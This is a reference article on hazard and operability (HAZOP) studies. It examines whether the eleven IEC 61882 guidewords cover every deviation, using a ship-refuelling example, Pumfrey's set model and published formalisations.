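# Sufficiency of the Standard HAZOP Guidewords and the "Other Than" Catch-All

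## How a HAZOP study uses guidewords

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured search for the ways a system could depart from its design. A small team divides the design into sections and asks how each one in turn might behave differently from what the designer intended. To generate these questions, the team applies the same short list of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to every section. When a departure looks believable, the team records its possible causes, its consequences, the existing protection and the recommended action. Chemical engineers devised the method for plants that move fluids through pipes, and engineers now also use it on railways, medical devices, software and written procedures.

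The international standard for the method is IEC 61882, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001) reprints the first edition word for word as a British standard. The IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is the second and current edition, and its contents are due to remain unchanged until 2028.

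### Where the words came from

The method began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a major British chemical company, in the early 1960s. According to *HAZOP*, a UK Ministry of Defence guidance page for defence projects, ICI had looked over its existing review techniques and concluded that their quality depended too heavily on who was on the study team. It asked its experts in method study to devise a formal technique and hand it to the engineers. In method study, an analyst asks the same few questions about each step of a job. Lihou (1990) reports that Elliott and Owen of ICI recommended asking what, how, when and where, with "why" as a further prompt.

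The first plant studied this way was a phenol plant. In *Trevor Kletz*, a profile of ICI's best-known safety adviser, Flavell-While credits Ken Gee, a production manager, who applied "critical examination" to the plant's design. ICI had used this technique on management decisions. The Society of Chemical Industry's *Safety first* (2016) describes a team of three meeting three days a week for four months. Critical examination was originally used to find alternatives to the present way of doing something. The phenol team went on to look for possible deviations and their consequences, and Kletz regarded the result as the first recognisable HAZOP.

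Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates the phenol study to 1964 and calls it method study. By his account, the fully developed technique did not appear until 1968, when Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led a trial on a boiler plant. ICI had been scaling up its plants quickly and badly needed such a technique. One plant had taken about three years to reach full capacity, and the company abandoned another within six months of starting it up. These histories are not quite consistent. In the Ministry's version, the company commissions a technique from its specialists, while in Flavell-While's, a manager borrows one. In all of them, the guidewords come from a routine for questioning work, which ICI first applied to jobs and decisions and later to pipes and vessels.

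People outside ICI learned the method in 1974, when the Institution of Chemical Engineers ran its first course on it, with ICI tutors. The Flixborough explosion had just killed 28 people at a British chemical works, and SCI reports that the course was fully booked. The Chemical Industries Association published a guide in 1977, which Lihou traces to a report by Knowlton and Shipley of ICI.

A fixed list of guidewords only partly resolves ICI's original complaint. It ensures that weak and strong teams face the same questions, but the answers still come from whoever is present. According to BSI, the study relies on specialists with "intuition and good judgement", and its success depends greatly on the leader's ability.

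### Node, element, design intent and deviation

The UK Ministry of Defence's example of refuelling at sea helps explain the rest of the vocabulary. A pump draws fuel oil from a storage tank on a tanker and sends it through fixed pipework and a flexible hose to a tank on the receiving ship. There is a manual valve on each side of the pump, another at the receiving ship, and a filter to keep solids out. The fuel flows at 500 litres a minute at ambient temperature, and its pressure on leaving the pump is at most 3 barg (3 bar above atmospheric pressure). The tanker's tank holds 50 cubic metres and the ship's tank 20, so filling the ship's tank from empty would take 40 minutes. Crew members measure the tank levels with a dipstick, start and stop the pump with a button beside it, and follow a written procedure for setting up the pipework and transferring the fuel.

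A **node** is the section of the system that the team examines at one time. (The standard's word is "part"; "node" is the usual word in industry.) It may be a piece of hardware or a step in a procedure. In the refuelling example, the hose, pump, filter and valves form one node. Teams choose small nodes for complex or dangerous systems and larger ones for simple systems, where small nodes would only slow the study down.

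An **element** is one feature of what the node should do. BSI suggests describing a node as a material that comes from a source, undergoes some activity and goes to a destination, which gives four elements. For the refuelling, these would be the fuel oil, the tanker's tank, the pumping and the ship's tank. Elements have characteristics, such as temperature, pressure or rate of flow, which the team can examine separately. The choice of elements is partly subjective, since there may be several equally good ways to divide the same node. The 2016 edition uses "property" instead of "element", with almost the same definition.

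The 2001 text defines the **design intent** as the "designer's desired, or specified range of behaviour". Because the intent is a range, a pump can run at 2 barg and still be within it, but not at 4 barg. The intent also includes desired behaviour, so it can cover things the designer wanted but never wrote down. BSI warns that most written intents cover only basic functions in normal operation and seldom mention corrosion, ageing or severe vibration, all of which the team must still consider.

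A **deviation** is any departure from the design intent, whether or not it is dangerous. If the pump delivers only 400 litres a minute, the refuelling takes longer and nobody gets hurt. The team would still want to know, which is why the method's name includes operability as well as hazard.

### The eleven words

A **guideword** is a word or phrase that names one type of deviation. IEC 61882 has seven basic guidewords and four more for time and order. The meanings here come from the standard, and the examples paraphrase BSI's examples for the process industry.

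| Guideword | Meaning in IEC 61882 | Example in a process plant |
|---|---|---|
| No (or not) | Complete negation of the design intent | No flow |
| More | Quantitative increase | Higher temperature |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Lower temperature |
| As well as | Qualitative modification/increase | Impurities in the material |
| Part of | Qualitative modification/decrease | Only part of a fluid transfer happens |
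| Reverse | Logical opposite of the design intent | Backward flow in a pipe |
| Other than | Complete substitution | Transfer of the wrong material |
| Early | Relative to the clock time | Cooling begins too soon |
| Late | Relative to the clock time | Cooling begins too late |
| Before | Relating to order or sequence | Mixing comes too early in the sequence |
| After | Relating to order or sequence | Mixing comes too late in the sequence |

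Some of these guidewords look similar but cover different deviations. "More" refers to a change in quantity, such as too much fuel, while "as well as" refers to a change in kind, such as water in the fuel. "Less" and "part of" differ in the same way. "Early" and "late" refer to clock time, while "before" and "after" refer to the order of steps, so a crew could open every valve in the right order but ten minutes late. "Other than" means complete substitution in this table, though engineers also read it more broadly.

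The 2016 edition keeps all eleven guidewords and their meanings but presents them differently. The first edition was a guide to studies "utilizing the specific set of guide words defined in this document", and its first table was titled "Basic guide words and their generic meanings". The IEC describes the second edition as a guide to studies "using guide words", and the titles of both tables now begin "Example of". Read literally, this makes the standard's own set one example of a guideword set. The new wording is weak grounds for any larger conclusion, because the IEC's summary of significant changes mentions only terminology and an improved case study. Both editions let a study leader add guidewords if the leader chooses them before the examination starts.

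### The examination, step by step

The team usually has four to seven members. The leader should not be close to the design team, and another member keeps the record. The designer explains how the system would respond to a deviation, and a user explains what that would mean in operation. BSI describes the sessions roughly as follows.

1. The leader picks a node and marks it on the drawing.
2. Someone who knows the design explains the node's intent, and the team identifies its elements.
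3. The leader takes one element and one guideword, and the team works out what the combination would mean. "No" with "pumping" means that no fuel moves.
4. The team decides whether that deviation is credible. If not, it goes on to the next combination.
5. For a credible deviation the team looks backward for causes and forward for consequences.
6. It notes any safeguards, meaning whatever already prevents, detects or signals the deviation. A safeguard does not excuse the team from recording the problem.
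7. It agrees on any action and puts a name against it.
8. The team repeats this for every guideword on every element, and then for every node.

The team can equally well take one guideword through all the elements before going on to the next. Either way, the team fills in a grid with guidewords down one side and elements along the other. Four elements and eleven guidewords make 44 cells for the refuelling node alone, without examining temperature or pressure separately. Many cells have no sensible meaning (it is hard to say what "reverse fuel oil" would be), and the team disregards those. Crawley prints a grid for offshore drilling with 15 parameters and seven guidewords, and only 39 of its 105 cells have a numbered entry. His guidewords are the standard seven, except that "change" replaces "part of".

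Crawley recommends turning each pair of parameter and guideword into concrete questions, and complains of chairpersons in the 1980s who just recited the pairs "in a staccato manner". For "no flow", the leader might ask what would happen if a particular pump tripped, then if a particular valve closed, and then what else could stop the flow.

In an example from the standard, a plant pumps materials A and B into a reactor, and A must always be in excess or the mixture may explode. When the team applies "no" to the transfer of A, it thinks of a stopped pump or a blocked line, sees that an explosion could follow, finds no safeguard on the drawing, and asks for a flow meter that shuts off B when the flow of A drops. When it applies "reverse", it sees that high pressure in the reactor could push the contents back into the supply tank, and it proposes a non-return valve. When it applies "other than"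 to material A, it considers the wrong substance being in the tank, but it accepts the current arrangement because staff already check the contents of each delivery.

How much of this the team writes down depends on the style of recording. In full recording, the team writes an entry for every combination it tried. In recording "by exception", it writes down only the problems it found and the follow-up actions. This makes the document shorter but, as BSI points out, does not show how thorough the study was. If a guideword is missing from a by-exception record, the team may have applied it and found no problem, or it may never have applied it.

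### The refuelling sheet

The UK Ministry of Defence publishes a sample sheet for its refuelling node. In condensed form, it reads:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Closed valve at pump inlet | Pump runs dry; damage, possible leak to sea, possible fire | Operator's training; local stop button | Cut-out for low level or dry running |
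| No flow | Closed valve at pump outlet | Pump overheats; damage and leak | As above; crew normally keep this valve open | Operator's checklist that includes valve positions |
| No flow | Blocked line or filter | As above | As above; clean fuel makes a blockage unlikely | None |
| Reverse flow | Siphoning when the crew disconnect the hose | Spill on ship and perhaps into the sea; fire hazard; fuel splashes operator | Operator closes valve first, wears gloves and goggles | Non-return valve in the line to the ship's tank |
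| More flow | Ruptured hose or pipe | Fuel discharges into the sea; possible fire | Hose and pipes rated for 7 barg, against a pump maximum of 3 | Spill-response procedures; review of fire-fighting equipment |

Each entry combines a guideword with "flow", a characteristic of the pumping, as is common in the process industries. The last row also shows that the match between an event and a guideword can be loose. A burst hose is listed under "more flow", presumably because the pump pushes against less resistance, although less fuel reaches the ship. In the standard's example of materials A and B, a leaking line comes under "as well as" because some of the material goes to the reactor and some goes elsewhere, while a fractured line comes under "other than" because none of it reaches the reactor. BSI expects such overlaps and advises teams to add cross-references.

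The sheet uses only the guidewords "no", "reverse" and "more". It has no entry for "less", "as well as", "part of" or "other than", and none for the four timing words, even though the crew carry out the transfer by hand and in a set order. No entry applies a guideword to the fuel itself or to either tank. The Ministry offers the sheet as "a simple example", so it is not evidence of how full studies of naval refuelling turn out. Still, the omissions are odd given the claim on the same page that the guidewords ensure "complete coverage of all possible problems".

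## What it means for a guideword set to be sufficient

The UK Ministry of Defence's promise of complete coverage could mean several things, and a list of guidewords can be sufficient in one sense but not in another. Writers on HAZOP often run three claims together, so it helps to name them:

- the classification claim: every deviation falls under at least one guideword;
- the prompting claim: a competent team, prompted by the guidewords, would think of every deviation that matters;
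- the hazard claim: the study finds every hazard.

The classification claim is about what the guidewords mean, so someone could settle it without assembling a team. The prompting claim is about people, so testing it requires evidence of which deviations teams think of. The hazard claim holds only if the team also works out correctly what each deviation would lead to, and if there are no hazards that a search for deviations would miss.

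### How the claims come apart

A guideword set containing only the word "different" would satisfy the classification claim by definition, because every deviation differs from the design intent. But asking how the pumping might be "different" would help a team little more than having no guideword at all. BSI warns that a guideword that is too general may not focus the study efficiently, while one that is too specific may limit ideas.

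The same gap exists with the standard words. Primatech, a consultancy that sells HAZOP training and software, discusses the combination of "as well as" with "flow", which means nothing until the team asks what else could happen while the material flows. One answer is a chemical reaction, such as a monomer (a substance whose small molecules can link into long chains) polymerising in a pipe and blocking it. Another is foaming. A team that thinks only of foaming has filled in the cell but missed the blockage. The classification claim still holds, since polymerisation falls under "as well as", but the prompting claim fails because the guideword didn't lead the team to think of polymerisation.

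Even a team that thinks of every deviation can miss a hazard if it considers them one at a time. Suppose the team is studying a tank that holds a liquid at room temperature. Under "as well as", it correctly concludes that an impurity would be harmless at room temperature. Under "more", it correctly concludes that the pure liquid would be stable when hot. But the impurity and the heat together would start a reaction that bursts the tank. The UK Ministry of Defence lists HAZOP's focus on single failures as a disadvantage and says that combinations may need a technique such as fault tree analysis, which works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations that could cause it.

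A hazard can also arise when equipment does what its designers intended. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, discusses the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators restarting the plant after replacing a catalyst warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed the gas discharge to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until a reactor exploded. The protection system had worked as designed, so a team that looked only for departures from its design intent would not have found the problem.

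Moerdijk is an imperfect counterexample, though, because the reactor pressure did leave its intended range, and "more pressure" is one of the most obvious deviations to consider. A team could have started there and worked back to the closed discharge, but having "more pressure" on the worksheet does not ensure that anyone will make that connection.

### What guidelines and consultants promise

Primatech makes the classification claim almost in its pure form when it writes that "any conceivable deviation from design intent can be generated" by applying a standard guideword to a process parameter. This means that any deviation someone names will fit under a guideword and a parameter, but not that anyone will name it. Primatech adds that the challenge is to make sure the team considers all the important deviations.

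Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies*, which introduces a 2015 journal critique by Paul Baybutt, grants that HAZOP may in theory be capable of identifying hazard scenarios thoroughly, but calls this unlikely in practice. The weaknesses it lists include the limitations of guidewords, the difficulty of identifying important deviations, and a "deceptive sense of security" that comes from the method's apparent structure. A guideword set can therefore have a category for every deviation even if a study that uses it misses some of them.

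The New South Wales Department of Planning goes further in its *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), stating that the guidewords ensure that the team's questions "will explore every conceivable way" in which operation could deviate from the design intention. This is a prompting claim because it concerns the questions a team asks, and a strong one because it does not limit them to deviations that matter. *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies*, a text hosted by the University of Auckland, contains nearly the same phrase.

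The promise is ambiguous because "conceivable" could mean conceivable by the people in the room or by anyone. Under the first reading, the department promises only that the team will explore whatever it can think of. The second is a much larger promise, which the department's own guidance does not support. According to the same guidelines, a study's effectiveness depends on accurate information, the "skills and insights" of the team and the competence of the chairperson, among other things. The department also tells teams to review the drawing as a whole, using additional guidewords, after going through it line by line. The wording matters because the department uses HAZOP in approving hazardous plants and expects the report to satisfy the consent authority that the developer has addressed the potential hazards.

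The UK Ministry of Defence comes closest to making the hazard claim. It refers to "all possible problems", and its stated aims for a study show that these include hazards as well as operating difficulties. Elsewhere on the page it says, more cautiously, that the method "should identify all hazardous deviations". It then lists disadvantages that are hard to reconcile with the stronger statement. Besides the focus on single failures, it says that success depends on the leader and the team's knowledge, and that the method needs modification for hazards outside process plants.

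Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, combines two of the claims when it says that pairing parameters with keywords should make it possible to cover exhaustively "all the potential deviations or problems". But a deviation may cause no problem, as when a pump runs slightly slowly, and a serious problem may require two deviations, as with the burst tank.

### IEC's two conditions

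IEC 61882 is more careful. As BSI reprints it, the 2001 text does not assert that the guidewords cover everything. It says what would have to be true for a study to achieve "a comprehensive hazard identification":

1. The elements and their characteristics must cover all relevant aspects of the design intent.
2. The guidewords must cover all deviations.

The two conditions correspond to the rows and columns of the grid. If a guideword is missing, the grid lacks a row, and the team never asks about that type of deviation for any element. Even a perfect set of guidewords will not help with a missing element, because the grid has no column where the team would apply them. Suppose the team in the refuelling example leaves out the distance between the two ships. Applying "more" to that distance would raise the possibility of a stretched hose. Without that column, the team will consider the ships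 drifting apart only if someone happens to think of it while discussing something else.

Teams may well fail the condition on elements more often than they realise. Baybutt (2014), in *Design intent for hazard and operability studies*, reports that practitioners often generate deviations from a short checklist of process parameters, and argues that this likely causes them to miss scenarios. Primatech gives an example in which the choice of parameter affects the choice of guideword. A practitioner might try to file "incorrect ratio of materials" under "part of" and "composition", but Primatech says that the parameter is really the ratio itself and that the best guideword for it is "other than". A team with only "composition" on its checklist might miss the deviation, or have to record it under a parameter that does not quite fit.

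This also limits what anyone can conclude from Primatech's statement about "any conceivable deviation", because the statement leaves teams free to choose whatever parameter they need. Accounting for every deviation is much easier with that freedom than with the dozen or so parameters on a typical checklist. Whether the standard guidewords meet their own condition is a separate question that depends on their definitions.

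Both conditions are necessary for comprehensive identification, but BSI does not call them sufficient. It says the role of a guideword is to stimulate imaginative thinking, "thereby maximizing the chances of study completeness", which is much weaker than ensuring completeness. It makes the study leader responsible for ensuring comprehensive coverage. The leader should also test the proposed guidewords against the system and confirm that they are adequate, but the standard gives no procedure for doing so.

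BSI states that there can be "no guarantee that all hazards or operability problems will be identified" and that the study of a complex system should not depend entirely on HAZOP. The team could miss some hazards whatever guidewords the leader chose, because a hazard may come from an interaction between nodes that the team examines separately, or from an activity that does not appear in the design documents.

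The second edition partly addresses the problem of missing activities. According to Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), it suggests extra, non-specific prompts such as access and maintenance, followed by a final "common sense check" with a checklist. The grid therefore seems insufficient on its own.

### Pumfrey's four sets

Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, offers a more exact way to state the coverage claim. While he was developing SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for software, engineers at BAe Dynamics tried it on part of a frigate's weapons control system. They were unsure whether every deviation that a guideword suggested had to exist, so Pumfrey drew a diagram of four sets to clear this up. The refuelling examples below do not come from his thesis.

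| Set | Definition | Example from the refuelling |
|---|---|---|
| Possible (P) | All the ways in which the system can actually deviate from its intended behaviour | Every real way for the transfer to go wrong, including ways nobody has imagined |
| Actual (A) | The possible deviations that will occur in testing or service | A hose that bursts during a transfer |
| Suggested (S) | The deviations that the guidewords prompt and the analysis considers | No flow, reverse flow, more flow |
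| Expected (E) | The suggested deviations for which the analysis identifies credible causes | Reverse flow, because fuel can siphon back when the crew disconnect the hose |

By definition, every actual deviation is possible (A ⊆ P) and every expected deviation is suggested (E ⊆ S). No definition connects P with S. The coverage claim is that **every possible deviation is suggested** (P ⊆ S).

Pumfrey thinks this almost certainly fails, writing that the suggested set of deviations "will almost certainly exclude some which are possible". The set will also include some impossible deviations, but considering these only takes up the team's time. This is an expert's judgement, since he gives no proof or count of missed deviations, and it concerns SHARD's guidewords, not the IEC set. However, he attributes the mismatch between expected and possible deviations to analysts predicting behaviour from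 incomplete or uncertain information, which a team using the IEC guidewords must also do.

Pumfrey's verdict does not quite refute the prompting claim, which concerns only the deviations that matter. If every deviation missing from S were trivial, P ⊆ S would be false but the prompting claim could still be true. Pumfrey does not say how serious he expects the missing deviations to be, but a team would be lucky to overlook only harmless ones.

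Without the words "and considered" in its definition, S would contain everything that the guidewords could describe, whether or not anyone thought of it, and P ⊆ S would become the classification claim. The frigate study contains a small example of that claim. The two launchers coordinated through a sequence of messages, and the analysts debated which guidewords to use for a corrupted sequence. Pumfrey says that omission (a missing message) and commission (an unwanted one) can represent any corrupted sequence, while timing deviations alone cannot always do so. Suppose that the correct order is A, B, C and the controller receives A, C, B. An analyst can describe this as a B missing from its proper place and an unwanted B after C. Being able to describe every scrambled sequence this way does not show which ones would let both launchers fire.

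With "and considered" restored, S depends on who does the analysis. In an earlier study, two researchers did most of the work together, but one attempted parts of it alone. Pumfrey reports that working alone produced significantly less progress per hour of effort, and his impression was that the main problems were running out of ideas and getting bogged down in detail. When the two worked together, one person's suggestion would prompt related ideas from the other. This is an informal observation from a single project, but it is consistent with the guidewords supplying only some of the ideas. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, likewise connect the remaining challenges of HAZOP with the quality of human imagination.

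A team can also discard a possible deviation after someone has suggested it. In Pumfrey's scheme, only expected deviations need further consideration as potential hazards, so the team sets aside any deviation for which it finds no plausible cause. This is sensible because the team shouldn't have to protect against things that cannot happen, but it relies on the team being right about what can happen. At Moerdijk, according to Leveson, everyone believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. A team with the same belief could have considered a runaway reaction and dismissed it. The deviation would then have been in S but not in E, and a better guideword would not have helped.

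No team can confirm that P ⊆ S for its own study. Pumfrey says that only a notional "perfect observer" with complete knowledge of the system could determine P. However, a single deviation in service that the team never considered is enough to refute the claim, because every actual deviation is a possible one. To recognise such a case, investigators need to know what was in S, which a record by exception does not show.

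## Whether the standard words cover every kind of deviation

The definitions of the guidewords are enough to test whether every deviation falls under at least one of them. The derivation below is original to this reference but builds on BSI and Primatech's published definitions. It divides a design intent into quantities, things that should happen, and their timing, then looks for departures that no guideword describes.

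### Measured quantities

Suppose the refuelling pump should deliver between 480 and 520 litres a minute. (The Ministry of Defence gives only the figure of 500, so the margin is hypothetical.) A flow outside this range must be either above 520 or below 480. More generally, if the intended range runs from a to b, and a is above zero, an actual value x can depart from the range in only four ways:

- "more": x is greater than b;
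- "less": x is less than a but above zero;
- "no": x is zero;
- "reverse": x is below zero, which is possible only for quantities that have a direction, such as flow.

These words cover every number outside the range. "More" and "less" alone would be enough, since a flow of zero or minus 50 is also less than 480. But a stopped pump and a backflow have different causes from a slow pump, so separate words for them are helpful. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (2015) uses the same idea in a formal notation, which records whether an actual value is greater than, less than or equal to the nominal one.

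An intended range can also have a gap in it. For example, a pump might be allowed to run slowly or fast, but not at a middle speed that shakes the pipework. That middle speed is above the slow range and below the fast one, so the guidewords "more" and "less" both apply.

A required relation between two quantities is harder to cover with the standard words. In BSI's reactor example, the flow of material A must always exceed the flow of material B. Suppose A may flow at 8 to 12 litres a minute and B at 6 to 10. If A flows at 8 and B at 10, each is within its own range, but the mixture could explode. A team that listed only the two separate flows would have no deviation to record. BSI avoids this by writing the relation into the element, as "Transfer (at a rate >B)", so that "less" applies as soon as A no longer flows faster than B.

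### Things that should happen

Some parts of an intent are not quantities. Diesel is neither more nor less than petrol, so "more" and "less" cannot describe a delivery of the wrong fuel. For this kind of intent, the team can ask how much of the intention the system achieves (all, some or none) and whether anything else happens. There are only six possible combinations:

| Intention achieved | Nothing else happens | Something else happens |
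|---|---|---|
| All | Intended behaviour | As well as |
| Some | Part of | *No single word* |
| None | No | Other than |

The placement of the words closely follows the published definitions. Primatech defines "no" as achieving no part of the intention while nothing else happens, and "other than" as achieving no part of the intention while "something quite different" happens. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), which adapts the method to robots that work near people, uses nearly the same wording for this strict sense of "other than". Both sources define "as well as" as achieving all of the intention together with something else.

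The mixed cell, where the system achieves only part of the intention and also does something else, therefore has no guideword of its own. "As well as" does not fit because it requires the whole intention to be achieved. "Part of" fits but leaves out the addition. To describe the whole event, a team has to use "part of" for what is missing and "as well as" for what is extra, reading "as well as" in the IEC's looser sense of a qualitative increase.

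A leaking hose is a simple example, since some of the fuel reaches the ship and the rest goes into the sea. BSI's reactor worksheet splits a leak similarly. Besides the entry under "as well as", it lists leakage as a possible cause of "less" transfer, with explosion as the consequence. It uses "less" instead of "part of" because the shortfall is a quantity. A team that used only one of the two words could miss part of the problem.

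If the team divides the intent finely enough, no deviation falls in the mixed cell, where some of the intention is achieved and something else happens. In BSI's example, an operator making a plastic component puts resin, hardener and a powder into a vessel. Suppose the operator adds the wrong material instead of the hardener. This deviation is mixed when compared with the whole recipe. But the single instruction to add hardener has no parts, so it can't be partly achieved. Compared with that instruction, none of the intention is achieved and something else happens, so BSI files the deviation under "other than".

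"Reverse" does not need its own cell either, because it is a special case of strict "other than". If the opposite of the intention happens, the intention is not achieved and something else happens. BSI's list of deviation types also puts both words under "Substitution".

The grid depends on a sensible reading of "something else". During any refuelling, the tide moves and someone on board makes tea, but nobody would call these deviations. An addition is a deviation only if it conflicts with the intent, so the intent has to include limits as well as aims. If nobody has specified or wanted water-free fuel, water in the fuel is by definition not a deviation.

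### Time and order

The argument for quantities also works for times. If the crew should start the pump between 10:00 and 10:05, they can deviate by starting it early, late or not at all. Duration is a quantity, so "more" and "less" cover it. In BSI's recipe, the blender should run for 15 minutes, so running it for 20 would be "more". The operator must also pour the final mixture into moulds within 5 minutes. Pouring after that limit is "late" if the 5 minutes are measured from the end of stirring.

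For order, suppose step X should come before step Y. If Y comes first, Y is "before" its proper place and X is "after" its own, so either word classifies the deviation. If the steps happen at the same time, "as well as" applies, since BSI gives simultaneous execution of another step as an example of it. In a longer procedure, any wrong order has at least one pair of steps reversed, so "before" and "after" cover every reordering. A skipped step is "no", and a repeated one is "as well as".

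The classification claim is therefore true only if the stated intent includes every relevant quantity, event, time and relation. Any departure from the intent then falls under one of the eleven words, or under "part of" and "as well as" together. This condition is the IEC's requirement that the elements cover all relevant aspects of the intent, and it is hard to meet.

### The refuelling example with all eleven words

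The table below applies every word, including the eight missing from the Ministry's sample sheet, to the refuelling, with the ship's tank empty at the start. The rows for "no" and "reverse" come from the Ministry's sheet, and the others are illustrations.

| Guideword | Applied to | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Pumping | No fuel moves because the inlet valve is closed | Pump runs dry |
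| More | Pumping time | Pump runs for 50 minutes instead of 40 | 5,000 litres overflow |
| Less | Flow rate | Partly blocked filter halves the flow | Transfer takes 80 minutes |
| As well as | Fuel oil | Water in the fuel | Ship's engine stops at sea |
| Part of | Written procedure | Crew connect the hose but skip the dipstick check | Nobody knows how much room the tank has |
| Reverse | Pumping | Fuel siphons back when the crew disconnect the hose | Spill |
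| Other than | Fuel oil | Wrong fuel | Engine damage |
| Other than | Ship's tank | Fuel goes into the wrong tank, such as one for drinking water | Contaminated water |
| Early | Starting the pump | Pump starts ten minutes before the agreed time | Nobody on the ship is watching for leaks |
| Late | Stopping the pump | Crew press the stop button five minutes late | 2,500 litres overflow |
| Before | Starting the pump | Crew start the pump before opening the outlet valve | Pump overheats |
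| After | Closing the valve | Crew close the valve after disconnecting the hose | Fuel siphons out |

Some of the new rows only give causes for events that the Ministry of Defence had already listed. For instance, starting the pump too soon can result in pumping against a closed outlet valve. But the row for "after" is more useful than it looks, because the Ministry's safeguard against siphoning depends on the operator closing the valve first, and this row raises the possibility that the operator doesn't.

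The team cannot classify water in the fuel, the wrong fuel or the wrong tank by asking about flow. The wrong fuel, for example, can move at exactly 500 litres a minute, in the right direction, for exactly 40 minutes. To find these three deviations, the team has to apply qualitative guidewords to the fuel and the tank.

### Oscillation, drift and mistaken intent

Suppose the flow swings between 400 and 600 litres a minute, with an average of 500. After 40 minutes the ship has its 20,000 litres, and the average is within the intended range of 480 to 520. If that range applies at every moment, the standard words cover the case, since the flow is sometimes "more" and sometimes "less". If the intent specifies only the average, there is no deviation.

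This is because two histories, unlike two numbers, cannot always be put in order. One flow can be above another at noon and below it a minute later, so its history as a whole is neither more nor less. The team can instead apply "more" to a characteristic that is a single number, such as the size or frequency of the swings. This also covers a small oscillation that stays within the permitted range but shakes a coupling loose. The guidewords are adequate here, but the team needs an extra column for the characteristic, which it may not think to add if the written intent covers only normal operation.

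Related methods have similar problems. Pumfrey describes functional failure analysis, an aerospace technique whose first prompt is "function not provided". For a repeating function, this could mean one brief loss, a series of brief losses or a permanent loss, and he notes that their effects may be quite different. Heimdahl, Choi and Whalen, in *Deviation Analysis Through Model Checking*, found a comparable gap in an automated analysis of software specifications. Their earlier version of the analysis examined one step at a time, so it could not show how a series of errors would affect the system. They point out that stability can only be checked over several steps.

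Slow drift is easier to classify but harder to notice. If a clogging filter reduces the flow from 500 litres a minute by one litre each week, the flow stays within its range for 20 weeks and then becomes "less". Until then the flow has not deviated, though its rate of change may have, if the team thought to include it. The process causing the drift can also have its own entry. BSI's reactor worksheet lists corrosion, erosion, crystallisation and decomposition under "as well as", as things that might happen while material A is flowing.

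BSI also recommends periodic reviews to counteract "creeping change", and says the design documents used in a study should be up to date. These recommendations can conflict. If staff keep revising the documented range to match how the plant now runs, the drift never counts as a deviation, however large it becomes. To catch the drift, a review would need to compare the plant with its original intent as well as its current one.

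The third case is a system that does what its designers intended when the intention was wrong. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) states HAZOP's underlying assumption that a problem can arise only when something deviates from the intended design. BSI places verification of the design intent outside the study, although the leader should check that the intent is correct and complete enough for the study to proceed. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, counts flawed requirements among the causes of accidents that traditional safety techniques overlook. His example is fault tree analysis, but the criticism applies at least as well to HAZOP, which takes the design intent as its baseline.

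Suppose the air vent on the ship's tank can handle only 400 litres a minute. A pump delivering its intended 500 does not deviate, so no guideword applies to the pumping. The team might still find the problem under "more pressure" in the tank, if the tank has a pressure limit and the team examines it. A mistake in the intent for one element will often show up as a deviation in another, much as the pressure did at Moerdijk. If no element records the limit, the team has nothing to apply the guidewords to.

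This refutes the hazard claim. It doesn't refute the classification claim, because harm from behaviour that matches the intent is not a deviation. BSI's definition of intent includes what the designer "desired", and no designer desires an explosion, so the hazard claim could be defended by counting every accident as a deviation. But then the team could no longer use the written intent to recognise deviations. It would have to know already which behaviour is harmful, which is what the study was supposed to find out.

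### Published attempts to formalise the guidewords

Several researchers have tried to make parts of HAZOP precise enough for a computer or a proof. The most mathematical work deals with quantities. In *Software Deviation Analysis*, Reese and Leveson built guidewords and deviations into an automated procedure for software. Heimdahl and colleagues describe the procedure as calculating with categories instead of numbers, so that a very high positive value multiplied by a normal negative one gives a "very low" negative one. Heimdahl and colleagues found this too imprecise and used intervals instead. If x should be between 0 and 10, and a sensor can read up to 1 too low or 3 too high, then an output of 2x should be between 0 and 20 but may be anywhere between −2 and 26.

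Intervals show how far the whole range can move, but not how far a particular correct output can. Heimdahl and colleagues therefore ran two copies of the same system model, one with correct inputs and one with a specified error, and used a model checker (a program that searches the states a model can reach) to test whether the outputs always stayed close enough. This method gives "more" and "less" an exact meaning, but it can't represent water in the fuel unless someone has already defined a variable for water. It also assumes that the software is correct when its inputs are correct, which excludes mistaken intent.

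*Case Study*, a chapter on a communications bus that carries messages between a car's sensors, controllers and actuators, applies 14 guidewords to the properties of a message. These are the standard eleven plus "faster", "slower" and "where else". By the derivation above, the three additions are not needed for coverage, since "faster" and "slower" are "more" and "less" applied to speed, and "where else" is "other than" applied to the destination.

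Applied to the content of a message, "more", "less", "part of", "reverse" and "other than" all lead to the same property, *Corrupted*, which means that the content differs from the original. *Lost*, *Phantom* (a message that nobody sent) and delivery to the wrong receiver have their own definitions. *Corrupted* covers every change of content, but it does not distinguish a command to brake harder that arrives as a command to brake lightly from a command to steer left that arrives as a command to steer right. "Less" and "reverse" would distinguish them if they were applied to the commands themselves.

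The same chapter mentions a railway study in which HAZOP was "entirely superfluous" because the analysts had derived a demonstrably complete set of safety requirements without it. Deriving requirements this way is a real alternative to relying on guidewords, but the proof of completeness presumably covers only what the analysts' vocabulary could express. The requirements would omit any relevant property that nobody had put into the vocabulary, just as a HAZOP grid omits any element that nobody listed.

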